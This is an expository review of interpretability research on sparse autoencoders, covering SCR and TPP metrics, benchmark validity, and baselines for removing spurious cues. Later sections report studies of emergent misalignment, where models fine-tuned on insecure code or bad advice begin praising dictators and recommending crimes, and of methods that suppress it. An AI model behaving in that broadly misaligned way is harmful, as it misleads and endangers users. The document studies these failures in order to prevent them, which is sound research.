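One control is an untrained SAE, and another is an SAE trained normally on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing about text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used the second control on a wide range of Pythia models. In many settings, SAEs for the random models had similar fidelity to SAEs for the trained models, and their features received similar interpretability scores from an automated judge.

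SAEBench includes a version of this experiment with SCR and TPP, comparing TopK SAEs trained on a trained Pythia-1B with ones trained on the same model with its initial random weights. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on SCR, but those from the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign that TPP is a bad measure, because probes on the random model start with lower accuracy, which makes the changes hard to compare. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the reassuring SCR result.

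In the same experiment, ordinary probes on the trained model averaged 94 per cent on the suite's classification tasks, which include professions, news topics and languages. On the random model they still averaged 84 per cent. A model with random weights gives every token its own arbitrary vector, so an average over a text still records roughly which words it contains, and that is apparently enough for most of these tasks.

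The trained model's advantage over the random model on SCR could arise even if SCR measured only word detection. In a trained model, the vectors for "she", "her" and "Mrs" have something in common, so one SAE feature can cover all three. In a random model the vectors are unrelated, so an SAE would need a feature for each word, and 20 ablations would cover fewer words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction under that constraint has almost no chance of reaching any particular concept that it didn't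 start near. The best of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal SAE; 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature; and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match normal SAEs, which is a slight overstatement. By their own significance tests, normal SAEs were better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on fact editing. But the differences are small, given that the baselines could barely learn any directions.

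SCR was not among their measures, and it would be a natural addition. SAEBench reports that SCR takes about six minutes per SAE, after 22 minutes of preparation. A high SCR score would not even show that an SAE had learned a feature for gender if SAEs with nearly random directions also scored well. If those SAEs scored badly, SCR would have passed a test that several other measures did poorly on.

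Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from the full data, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million tokens. SCR didn't rise consistently with the amount of data, and TPP barely changed. So an SAE can get a respectable score even if most of its features would not reappear in a better-trained SAE. This need not be a fault in SCR, since the few features that matter for gender could be among the first an SAE learns. But the score shouldn't be used as evidence of the quality of the other features.

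### What a higher score means

New SAE methods still report SCR in 2026. A higher score supports the fairly narrow claim that, with the same model, probe and number of ablations, one SAE concentrates more of the cue in its top features than another does. A method can achieve this in several ways, some of which have little to do with a better understanding of the model.

SAEBench found that for most designs, SCR fell as SAEs got wider. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a wide SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Ablating twenty features might remove gender completely when the SAE has a single feature for female words, but leave much of it when the SAE has separate features for "she" at the start of a sentence, "she" after a comma, and so on. The second SAE would score lower even though it describes the model in more detail. Matryoshka SAEs, which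 learn features at several levels of detail at once, did best on Gemma but showed no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how much duplicate features can matter. Gadgil and colleagues averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On professors and nurses, the ensemble scored 0.021, compared with 0.047 for one large SAE with the same total number of features. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the ensemble contains more gender features than the 20 they ablated. Each SAE also contributes only an eighth of the average, so if all eight had learned the same features, ablating 20 features would have the same effect as ablating two and a half in a single SAE.

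Gadgil and colleagues prefer boosting, which trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. Boosting scored 0.066 and beat the large SAE on all four pairs of professions, which they count as evidence of practical usefulness. But the confidence intervals overlap on every pair, and the scores are tiny. If the gap between the biased probe and the oracle were 31 points, as it was for Marks and colleagues on the same model, boosting would recover about 2 points and the large SAE about 1.5. The extra half a point probably wouldn't matter to anyone who wanted to remove gender. In 2024, a single TopK SAE on the same layer had already raised accuracy from 59 to 90 per cent, though with different settings.

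Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report a clearer gain. They constrain the direction an SAE uses to detect each feature to agree with the direction it uses to write that feature back. On Pythia-160M, this raised SCR at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, it helped only when more than about 110 features were active per token, and helped more as that number grew. They infer that their method is most useful when an SAE has to be selective about which features it activates, but the Gemma result suggests the opposite, because an SAE with more active features is less selective.

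The choice of ablation may also favour certain designs, much as it does in faithfulness scores. SCR sets features to zero, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this suits TopK SAEs, where zero clearly means that a concept is absent. In its experiments on Pythia-160M, a TopK SAE did well on SCR, while one of the paper's new designs did better on TPP. Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore make either SAE look better at separating concepts.

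Some recent work uses SCR to study changes in language models. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies models trained on their own output, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) studies models with some of their weights removed. Comparisons are riskier here because changing the model also changes the base and the oracle. If an ablation recovers 15 of 30 lost accuracy points in one model and 8 of 10 in another, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8, although accuracy improved more in the first model.

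The pruning paper also illustrates the formula in an appendix, using a base accuracy of 95 per cent, measured on the biased data, and a best accuracy of 75 per cent on unbiased data. An ablation would then score 0 if it left accuracy at 95 per cent, 1 if it lowered accuracy to 75, and 2 if it lowered accuracy to 55. However, the reported scores may well come from SAEBench's own code, which measures every accuracy on the balanced set.

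## When a spurious-correlation dataset is a valid benchmark

Researchers who remove spurious cues by changing a classifier's training, without looking inside the network, also need benchmarks to rank their methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark are often not the best on another. They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark, and these can also be applied to Bias in Bios.

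### Benchmarks that disagree

Yang and colleagues tested 22 methods on a range of datasets in a library called SubpopBench. Bell and colleagues used the published results to calculate the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies for each pair of datasets. In Waterbirds, a classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, and the spurious cue is whether the background shows land or water. In NICO++, it has to name objects, plants and animals photographed in settings such as grass or rock. Scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but came second to last on NICO++.

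The methods' scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the methods had not all reached the maximum score on either dataset. Bell and colleagues also found disagreement in WILDS, a separate collection of benchmarks.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. In the paper's own runs, three methods score 33.33, 35.56 and 37.78 per cent on NICO++, which match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45. If the worst group has only 45 examples, each answer changes the score by over 2 points, and chance could easily reorder the methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that its results for some correction methods fluctuated, most likely because the data for choosing settings had only two examples from each minority group.

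### Three requirements

The first requirement is that ordinary training produces a classifier that does worse on some groups than on others. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training data. If an ERM classifier is equally accurate on every group, a method has nothing to correct. Bell and colleagues measure the disparity by the standard deviation of the classifier's accuracy across groups.

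The second is discriminative power, which means that different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

The third is convergent validity, which here means agreeing more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. To measure similarity, Bell and colleagues define a statistic $K$ for how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

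$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

$X^{\mathrm{WG}}$ and $Y^{\mathrm{WG}}$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the ordinary classifier, and $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$ is the same model trained with more weight on examples from small groups. If the reweighted model gives the correct label of an example from the worst test group a probability of 0.8, and the ordinary model gives it 0.2, then $K$ for that example is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. A value near 0 means discouraging the model from using the cue makes little difference.

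$K$ depends on both how often the cue and label coincide and how easily a model can learn the cue. In tests on Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$ and adding noise to the birds raised it, as expected.

For each benchmark $i$, Bell and colleagues then fitted a line to its agreement $r_{ij}$ with every other benchmark $j$:

$$r_{ij} \approx \alpha_i - \beta_i\,|K_i - K_j|$$

The slope $\beta_i$ is the convergent validity score. Waterbirds scores 0.41, so its correlation with another benchmark is expected to fall by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. The table shows most of the results, including those for two datasets that Bell and colleagues built as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants has a geographical cue that a model can hardly detect.

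| Benchmark | Spurious cue | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | Background | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Region | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | Group identity mentioned | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
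| CheXpert | Patient's race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | Gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Background | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. They don't give cut-offs, and some verdicts are close. On discriminative power, MetaShift passes with a value of 2.95 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. ImageNetBG also had no background labels, so its groups were just the object classes. A dataset with a real background cue could have failed for that reason.

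The verdict on MultiNLI is shaky too. Only two of the benchmarks consist of text, so MultiNLI's slope must rest mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks. But Bell and colleagues say that $K$ isn't comparable between their text model and their image model.

The result on Animals vs. Plants is the most useful one for judging other tests. The dataset was built to have no practical spurious correlation, but it still met the first two requirements. A dataset can therefore produce uneven groups and separate methods without measuring how well those methods remove a cue.

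### Choosing a benchmark

Someone with a new dataset usually picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest averaging over only the valid ones, or calculating $K$ for the new dataset and using the method that performs best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested both approaches on each benchmark in turn, treating it as the new dataset, and on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different regions.

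Dropping the invalid benchmarks changed the recommended method from GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group, to ReSample, which draws small groups more often. ReSample did better on six of nine datasets. Picking the closest benchmark was possible for eight datasets and beat the usual practice on six of them, but by only about 0.3 points on average. Averaging over valid benchmarks gained about 0.8 points on the same eight. Bell and colleagues say only that the closest benchmark "may improve performance", and these results don't support a much stronger claim.

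Researchers later asked whether benchmarks contain a harmful cue at all. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on data from elsewhere, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that such benchmarks are usually unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious cues, because relying on a harmful cue would raise accuracy on data like the training data and lower it on data from elsewhere. They derive conditions under which a change in the data exposes reliance on a cue, and find that most leading datasets show accuracy on the line.

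Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. It could miss the condition in new patients without tubes. The article recommends benchmarks without accuracy on the line and, like Bell and colleagues, warns against averaging over datasets.

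A benchmark can also contain a harmful cue that its overall score hides. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for coherent groups of examples where the usual pattern reverses, so that higher accuracy on familiar data predicts lower accuracy on the group. In some cases, such a group made up more than half of the test set. Subsets that large are hard to dismiss, even though a search for reversals will tend to find some. Accuracy on the line is therefore a reason to check a dataset's subsets before discarding it.

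### Bias in Bios against the requirements

Bell and colleagues did not test Bias in Bios, so what follows is an inference from published figures. They also meant their requirements for training methods. For a test of interpretability, the second requirement has to include a comparison with methods that don't use the network's internals.

An ordinary classifier clearly fails on the professor and nurse task. The standard deviation across the four groups is about 37 points for Marks and colleagues' original classifier on Pythia, more than for any benchmark in the table above. The task also avoids accuracy on the line. A pure gender classifier would score 100 per cent on biographies like the training data and 50 per cent on the balanced set. A good profession classifier would score somewhat lower on biographies like the training data but much higher on the balanced set.

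But whether an ordinary classifier fails depends on how the experimenters chose the training set, and on the model and training settings. In *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a language model trained to separate Spanish code from English prose learned to recognise the language and ignored the difference between code and prose. By contrast, the Gemma probes that Karvonen and colleagues trained with large batches hardly used gender. Anyone who reuses the profession task with a new model has to check again that the ordinary classifier fails.

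The perfect correlation also makes $K$ impossible to calculate in the usual way, because the training set has no male nurses or female professors to reweight. One could use a probe trained on balanced data instead, but the result would not be comparable with the values in the table, so there is no simple way to find the benchmark closest to Bias in Bios.

The task meets the second requirement by Bell and colleagues' measure, but it fails on the comparison that matters, which is between retrained SHIFT and word deletion. Worst-group accuracy on Pythia has a standard deviation of about 27 points, again higher than for any benchmark in the table, across the original classifier, random ablation, concept bottleneck probing, SHIFT with and without retraining, and word deletion. Most of that spread comes from the gap between methods that work and methods that do nothing, while retrained SHIFT and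 word deletion are only 0.2 points apart.

A better method also has little room to stand out. The oracle, the probe trained on balanced data, scores less than 3 points above word deletion in the worst group, so even a method with a perfect account of the network could hardly beat deleting a list of pronouns by a convincing margin.

The evidence on the third requirement is thin. Marks and colleagues ran the same task on a second model, Gemma. Across their seven methods other than the oracle, worst-group accuracies on the two models correlate at about 0.86. But this repeats only one task, and concept bottleneck probing and SHIFT without retraining still swap places. A proper check would rank the same methods, including word deletion, on several tasks with different cues. The Amazon reviews in SCR are an obvious candidate, but the published comparisons on them leave out word deletion.

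*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) already implements part of such a design. It compares four ways of choosing which SAE features to ablate from Gemma-2-9B: gradient attribution, correlations between activations, the features that both select, and the difference between the two sets. Its tasks link demographic groups to names, professions and education levels. On race and gender stereotypes about professions, attribution-based ablations reduced bias without stopping the model from recognising demographics from names. Adding a filter for names and other revealing words to those tasks would show whether the filter's rank among the methods changes with the cue.

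Even close agreement between tasks could be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, warns that a single dimension of general ability may drive scores on many of them, whatever each is supposed to measure. For cue removal, the common factor could be how well a method finds individual words. If the cues in two datasets both consist of such words, the datasets could rank every method identically, and the agreement would show only that they share a shortcut. The comparison has to include a task whose cue isn't in individual words, where a method that only finds words should rank lower.

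### What a partial-input baseline proves

Language researchers have dealt with a similar problem since at least 2018. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, without the first, the premise. Researchers call such classifiers partial-input baselines. On six of ten datasets, they did better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, one of the largest, accuracy was 69.0 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

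In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got a similar result, 67 per cent, with a simple model that counts words and word pairs. They traced it to how crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. Workers who needed a contradiction often added a word like "nobody" or "never", and those who needed a neutral sentence, one that was merely possible, often added a purpose or cause. This made negation a clue to the label, and Bell and colleagues later tested that clue in MultiNLI.

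These results show that a model can score well on the datasets without doing the task. Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that existing models rely heavily on the clues. They split the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 per cent on the second. This gap suggests that the models rely on the clues, but examples without an obvious clue may also be harder for a model that uses both sentences properly.

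Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the second claim directly. They took examples that a shortcut model could solve, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old answer and get almost all of them wrong. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original flawed data, averaged 73 per cent accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI examples. The paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent, but it was only 42 per cent when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model used the premise in most cases, but the clues probably still misled it in some.

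Word deletion likewise shows that the profession test has a shortcut, but the two methods' similar accuracies can't show whether SHIFT relies on it. On Pythia, retrained SHIFT misclassifies 6.9 per cent of biographies, and word deletion on its best reported layer misclassifies 6.3 per cent. If both used the same test set, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.6 to 13.2 per cent of biographies.

Comparing the two classifiers' answers on each biography would narrow this down. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does something similar for AI judges that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's failed task. It reports the cases only the judge gets right separately from those only a simple predictor gets right, because the two can cancel out in the difference in accuracy. It also moves a cue within the record while leaving the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must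 come from the cue.

Labels can create a shortcut in the same kind of task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the runs could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures on the τ-bench benchmark. The remaining failures are labelled by convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the label almost always marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On failures with a verified step, the best rule based on position falls to near chance. The pronoun-based gender labels in Bias in Bios create a comparable shortcut.

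It's tempting to look for a dataset on which word deletion fails and treat that as a valid test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why that isn't enough. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
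| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Either code word alone is compatible with all three labels, so it doesn't help a classifier that sees only one sentence. A classifier that sees both can get the label from the pair of code words without understanding either sentence. Feng and colleagues found a milder version in real data. When they also gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, so it solved about 15 per cent of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. Similarly, a spurious cue could remain after any list of single words is deleted, yet be removed by a rule about pairs of words, without a circuit.

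## Tests in which deleting words is not enough

A more telling test than the profession task needs a spurious cue that researchers can't easily edit out of the text. It also needs a simple baseline with access to the same information as the interpretability method. If someone using SHIFT is allowed to know that gender is irrelevant, the baseline should be allowed to use that information too. Researchers also need to know what the method should find, because a method can raise accuracy by damaging a classifier in a way that happens to help.

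### A cue in almost every word

The experiment with Spanish code and English prose meets the first condition better than Bias in Bios does. Almost every word in a Spanish passage reveals its language, so deleting those words would leave little to classify. But someone could translate everything into English instead, which, like deleting words, requires no knowledge of the network.

The experiment covered 37 properties, including language, writing in capitals, using the first person, lying, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each of 663 pairs of properties, the experimenters had a language model write passages with all four combinations, trained classifiers on two of the combinations, and tested them on the other two. Because the experimenters knew both properties of every passage, they could see which one a classifier had learned.

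They found that they could give each property a strength, $s$, that roughly predicts the result:

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

$D_{AB}$ measures, in log-odds, how strongly the classifier favours property $A$ over property $B$ on passages where the two disagree. The experimenters left out one pair of properties at a time and used the other pairs to predict which of the two the classifier would favour. The predictions were correct for 92.4 per cent of pairs when they fine-tuned the language model (trained it further on the task) and for 96.5 per cent when they trained a probe.

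The ranking makes a subtle spurious cue hard to set up. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that first-person wording has a strength of 9 and lying has a strength of 2. A classifier trained on data where the two coincide will favor first-person wording by a margin of 7. If first-person wording is the intended signal, there is no error to correct. If lying is the intended signal, the classifier fails, but a filter can remove the cue by deleting words like "I" and "my". To make lying the spurious cue, a researcher would need an even weaker intended signal.

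These results come mostly from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and an AI system did most of the coding. The human experimenter gave the overall picture about an 80 per cent chance of being correct, but thought that at least one of the many conclusions was probably wrong. The experiment used prompts and extra labelled examples as remedies, so it doesn't show how well ablation would work on these pairs. The passages would be a good source of tasks for testing this.

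### A sentence in the prompt

An instruction can sometimes remove a cue that a word filter can't. Two papers from October 2025 share a main title and a similar idea, which is to ask the model for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. In one of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training response is in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model answers in English, but in capitals, once the instruction is removed. The suggested explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

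The other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tests a spurious correlation in sentiment analysis. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to predict sentiment from training data in which an unrelated concept was correlated with the rating, and the test data reversed the correlation. The best training instruction telling the model to rely on the concept recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named a different concept, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit depends on naming the right cue. The prompts also contained tags that made the concept easier to notice. Deleting the tags would be an obvious further baseline, though the remaining text might still reveal the concept.

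Inoculation prompting requires someone to know the cue but needs no disambiguating labels. Marks had thought concept bottleneck methods were the only alternative to SHIFT under those conditions. Inoculation prompting is another, at least when people can fine-tune the language model.

Naming the intended property in the prompt may not help a probe, though. In the experiment with the 37 properties, it usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards that property but barely moved a probe that averaged over the passage. The profession classifier was a probe of that kind, so ablation may still have an advantage over prompting there, even if it has none over deleting pronouns.

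### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT switches off features in a finished classifier. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does it while the language model is still learning. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the method ablates labelled concept directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation vector, one can remove the direction by replacing the vector with

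$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Removing the component of $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$ along $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Training then has to reduce the model's errors without using the first number. This is more demanding than retraining a probe after SHIFT, because the language model's own weights are changing and it may learn to represent the concept in another direction. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* lists Casademunt and colleagues' work among the follow-ups that found promising results on more complex data, but describes their settings as fairly toy.

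Emergent misalignment is a harder test for these methods. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code could also begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A filter on the code can't distinguish the two cases, because the code is nearly the same. Deleting every insecure line would also remove the narrow behaviour that the method is supposed to preserve. But the security-course version shows that changing the text around the code can be enough to prevent most of the broad misalignment.

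Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during fine-tuning on bad advice. To find them, Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from information the model carried forward from the prompt. A list of words in the response couldn't reproduce that difference. The profession task never required information carried forward from a prompt.

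Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, caused up to 45.4 per cent of its answers to be misaligned. These results are good evidence that the directions affect misalignment and don't just record the wording of a prompt.

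But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice. Its score for this, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required it to change by no more than 5 points. It's as if SHIFT had produced a classifier that ignored gender but couldn't recognise nurses. Part of the fall was automatic, because Nadaf took both scores from the same ratings of how aligned the answers were. Nadaf also suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the same disposition, so that there is no clean way to remove one and keep the other.

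When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that had already been fine-tuned, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. An ablation that works well during training may therefore be much less effective afterwards.

Nadaf also compared insecure code with the security-course version directly. In 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts, the first step of training on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the security-course version did. But by the end of training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the security-course models. The difference Betley and colleagues found was absent or even reversed, so on this model the contrast can't yet be used to test whether a method removes bad intent.

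### Blocking chosen SAE features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come closer to SHIFT because they work with SAE features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and then found the features in one layer that had changed most in average activation. They tested each candidate by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations. They kept 20 features for which steering made the original model misaligned and steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned model behave better.

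Next they fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty for moving those features towards misalignment. If $z_k$ is a feature's activation in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original, the penalty for one token is

$$\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k)^2$$

$K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 1 in the original model. If training raises it to 3, the penalty is 4, but if training lowers it to 0.5, there is no penalty. The model can therefore keep using the feature as much as it did before, whereas SHIFT would switch it off.

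Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the 20 features from financial advice to constrain training in six domains. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the narrow bad behaviour fell by only about 4 per cent. Penalising random features, or features chosen only by how much they had changed, worked partly or not at all.

They also compared their method with inoculation prompting, two kinds of steering, and a penalty for changing the model's outputs. Their method reduced misalignment more for the same loss of narrow behaviour. This is much better evidence for SAE features than the profession experiment, because there is no obvious way to do the task with a word filter, and the features outperformed several plausible alternatives.

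The comparison is less even than it looks, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their features using a model that was already misaligned, 44 prompts that brought the misalignment out, and a language model to judge the answers. An inoculation prompt requires none of these, though someone who had all three could use them to choose the best of many inoculation prompts. Like the biographies of male nurses in the profession task, the 44 prompts show where the intended and unintended behaviour differ.

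The task is also artificial, because few people want a model that gives bad financial advice but is otherwise well behaved. If bad advice had got into the training data by accident, the natural baseline would be to have another model find and discard those examples.

With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the SAE didn't prevent this, and a new search found other features in the same layer that could now control misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked both sets of features, misalignment stayed lower. The original 20 features had a large effect but didn't account for every way the model could become misaligned, like a circuit that contains only one of two pathways. Fine-tuning against a constraint could therefore also test whether a circuit is complete, although it can create a pathway that the original model never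 used.

None of this work tests whether an algorithm found the right connections. Ustaomeroglu and Qu screened features one at a time in a single layer, and Nadaf worked with directions without using an SAE.

### Ordinary probes as the baseline

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAEs help train better probes. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, such as one on whether a headline made the front page. Ordinary probes used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the final token. SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

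The researchers simulated someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods changed the choice on 14 datasets and slightly lowered average performance on test data. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

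Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the probes on eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language. This part of the study most resembles the profession task. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better. To find out why, they tried a method similar to SHIFT on three of the datasets. They took the eight most important features, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and removed the least relevant features.

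Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. The paper concluded that the third dataset needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the test data, so irrelevant features weren't the main problem.

On one task, the probe had to decide whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The most relevant feature was described as "mentions of living rooms" and had an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase. Anyone using SHIFT would have kept this feature, because its description matches the task almost perfectly. A person can correctly judge that a feature is relevant and still not notice that it depends on particular English words.

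Kantamneni and colleagues found a spurious cue through SAEs. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, an SAE feature that was mostly active on full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts often ended in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of web text and other material. The probe was most active on punctuation, so it would also have led them to the cue.

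They did this after they had already found the cue with the SAE, so it shows that people can find the cue without an SAE, but not that they would find it as easily. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that an SAE can separate several cues, while an ordinary probe gives only one direction. In this case, counting the last characters of each text would be simpler still, and removing those characters would remove the cue.

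A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for ungrammatical sentences also helped find wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. An ordinary probe found similar errors. On the sentences where the majority vote of three language models differed from the original label, the SAE feature was right considerably more often than the probe. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse on the remaining sentences.

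The strength of the baseline can decide the result. On 60 datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes 2.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers let the SAE probes use the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text. The result would have looked much more favourable to SAE probes if the researchers had improved only those.

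### Removing a stereotype and keeping the knowledge

The classifier in the profession task doesn't need to know about gender, but a general language model often has to know about gender or race in one context and ignore it in another. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* tests this by having an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B label lists of names and professions with a race or gender. The aim is to make the model's labels for professions more even without reducing its accuracy on names.

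Shan and Mueller chose features either by attribution, as SHIFT does, or by correlation, and took the top 100 per layer with each method. The correlation method picks the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a demographic label, whether or not those features affect the answer.

Ablating the attribution features for gender and names reduced gender bias in professions by 6.1 per cent and slightly raised accuracy on names. For race, the same approach reduced bias by 34.2 per cent and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1 per cent. Ablating features chosen by correlation could do more damage, in one case lowering accuracy at identifying race from names by 14.5 per cent while barely reducing bias.

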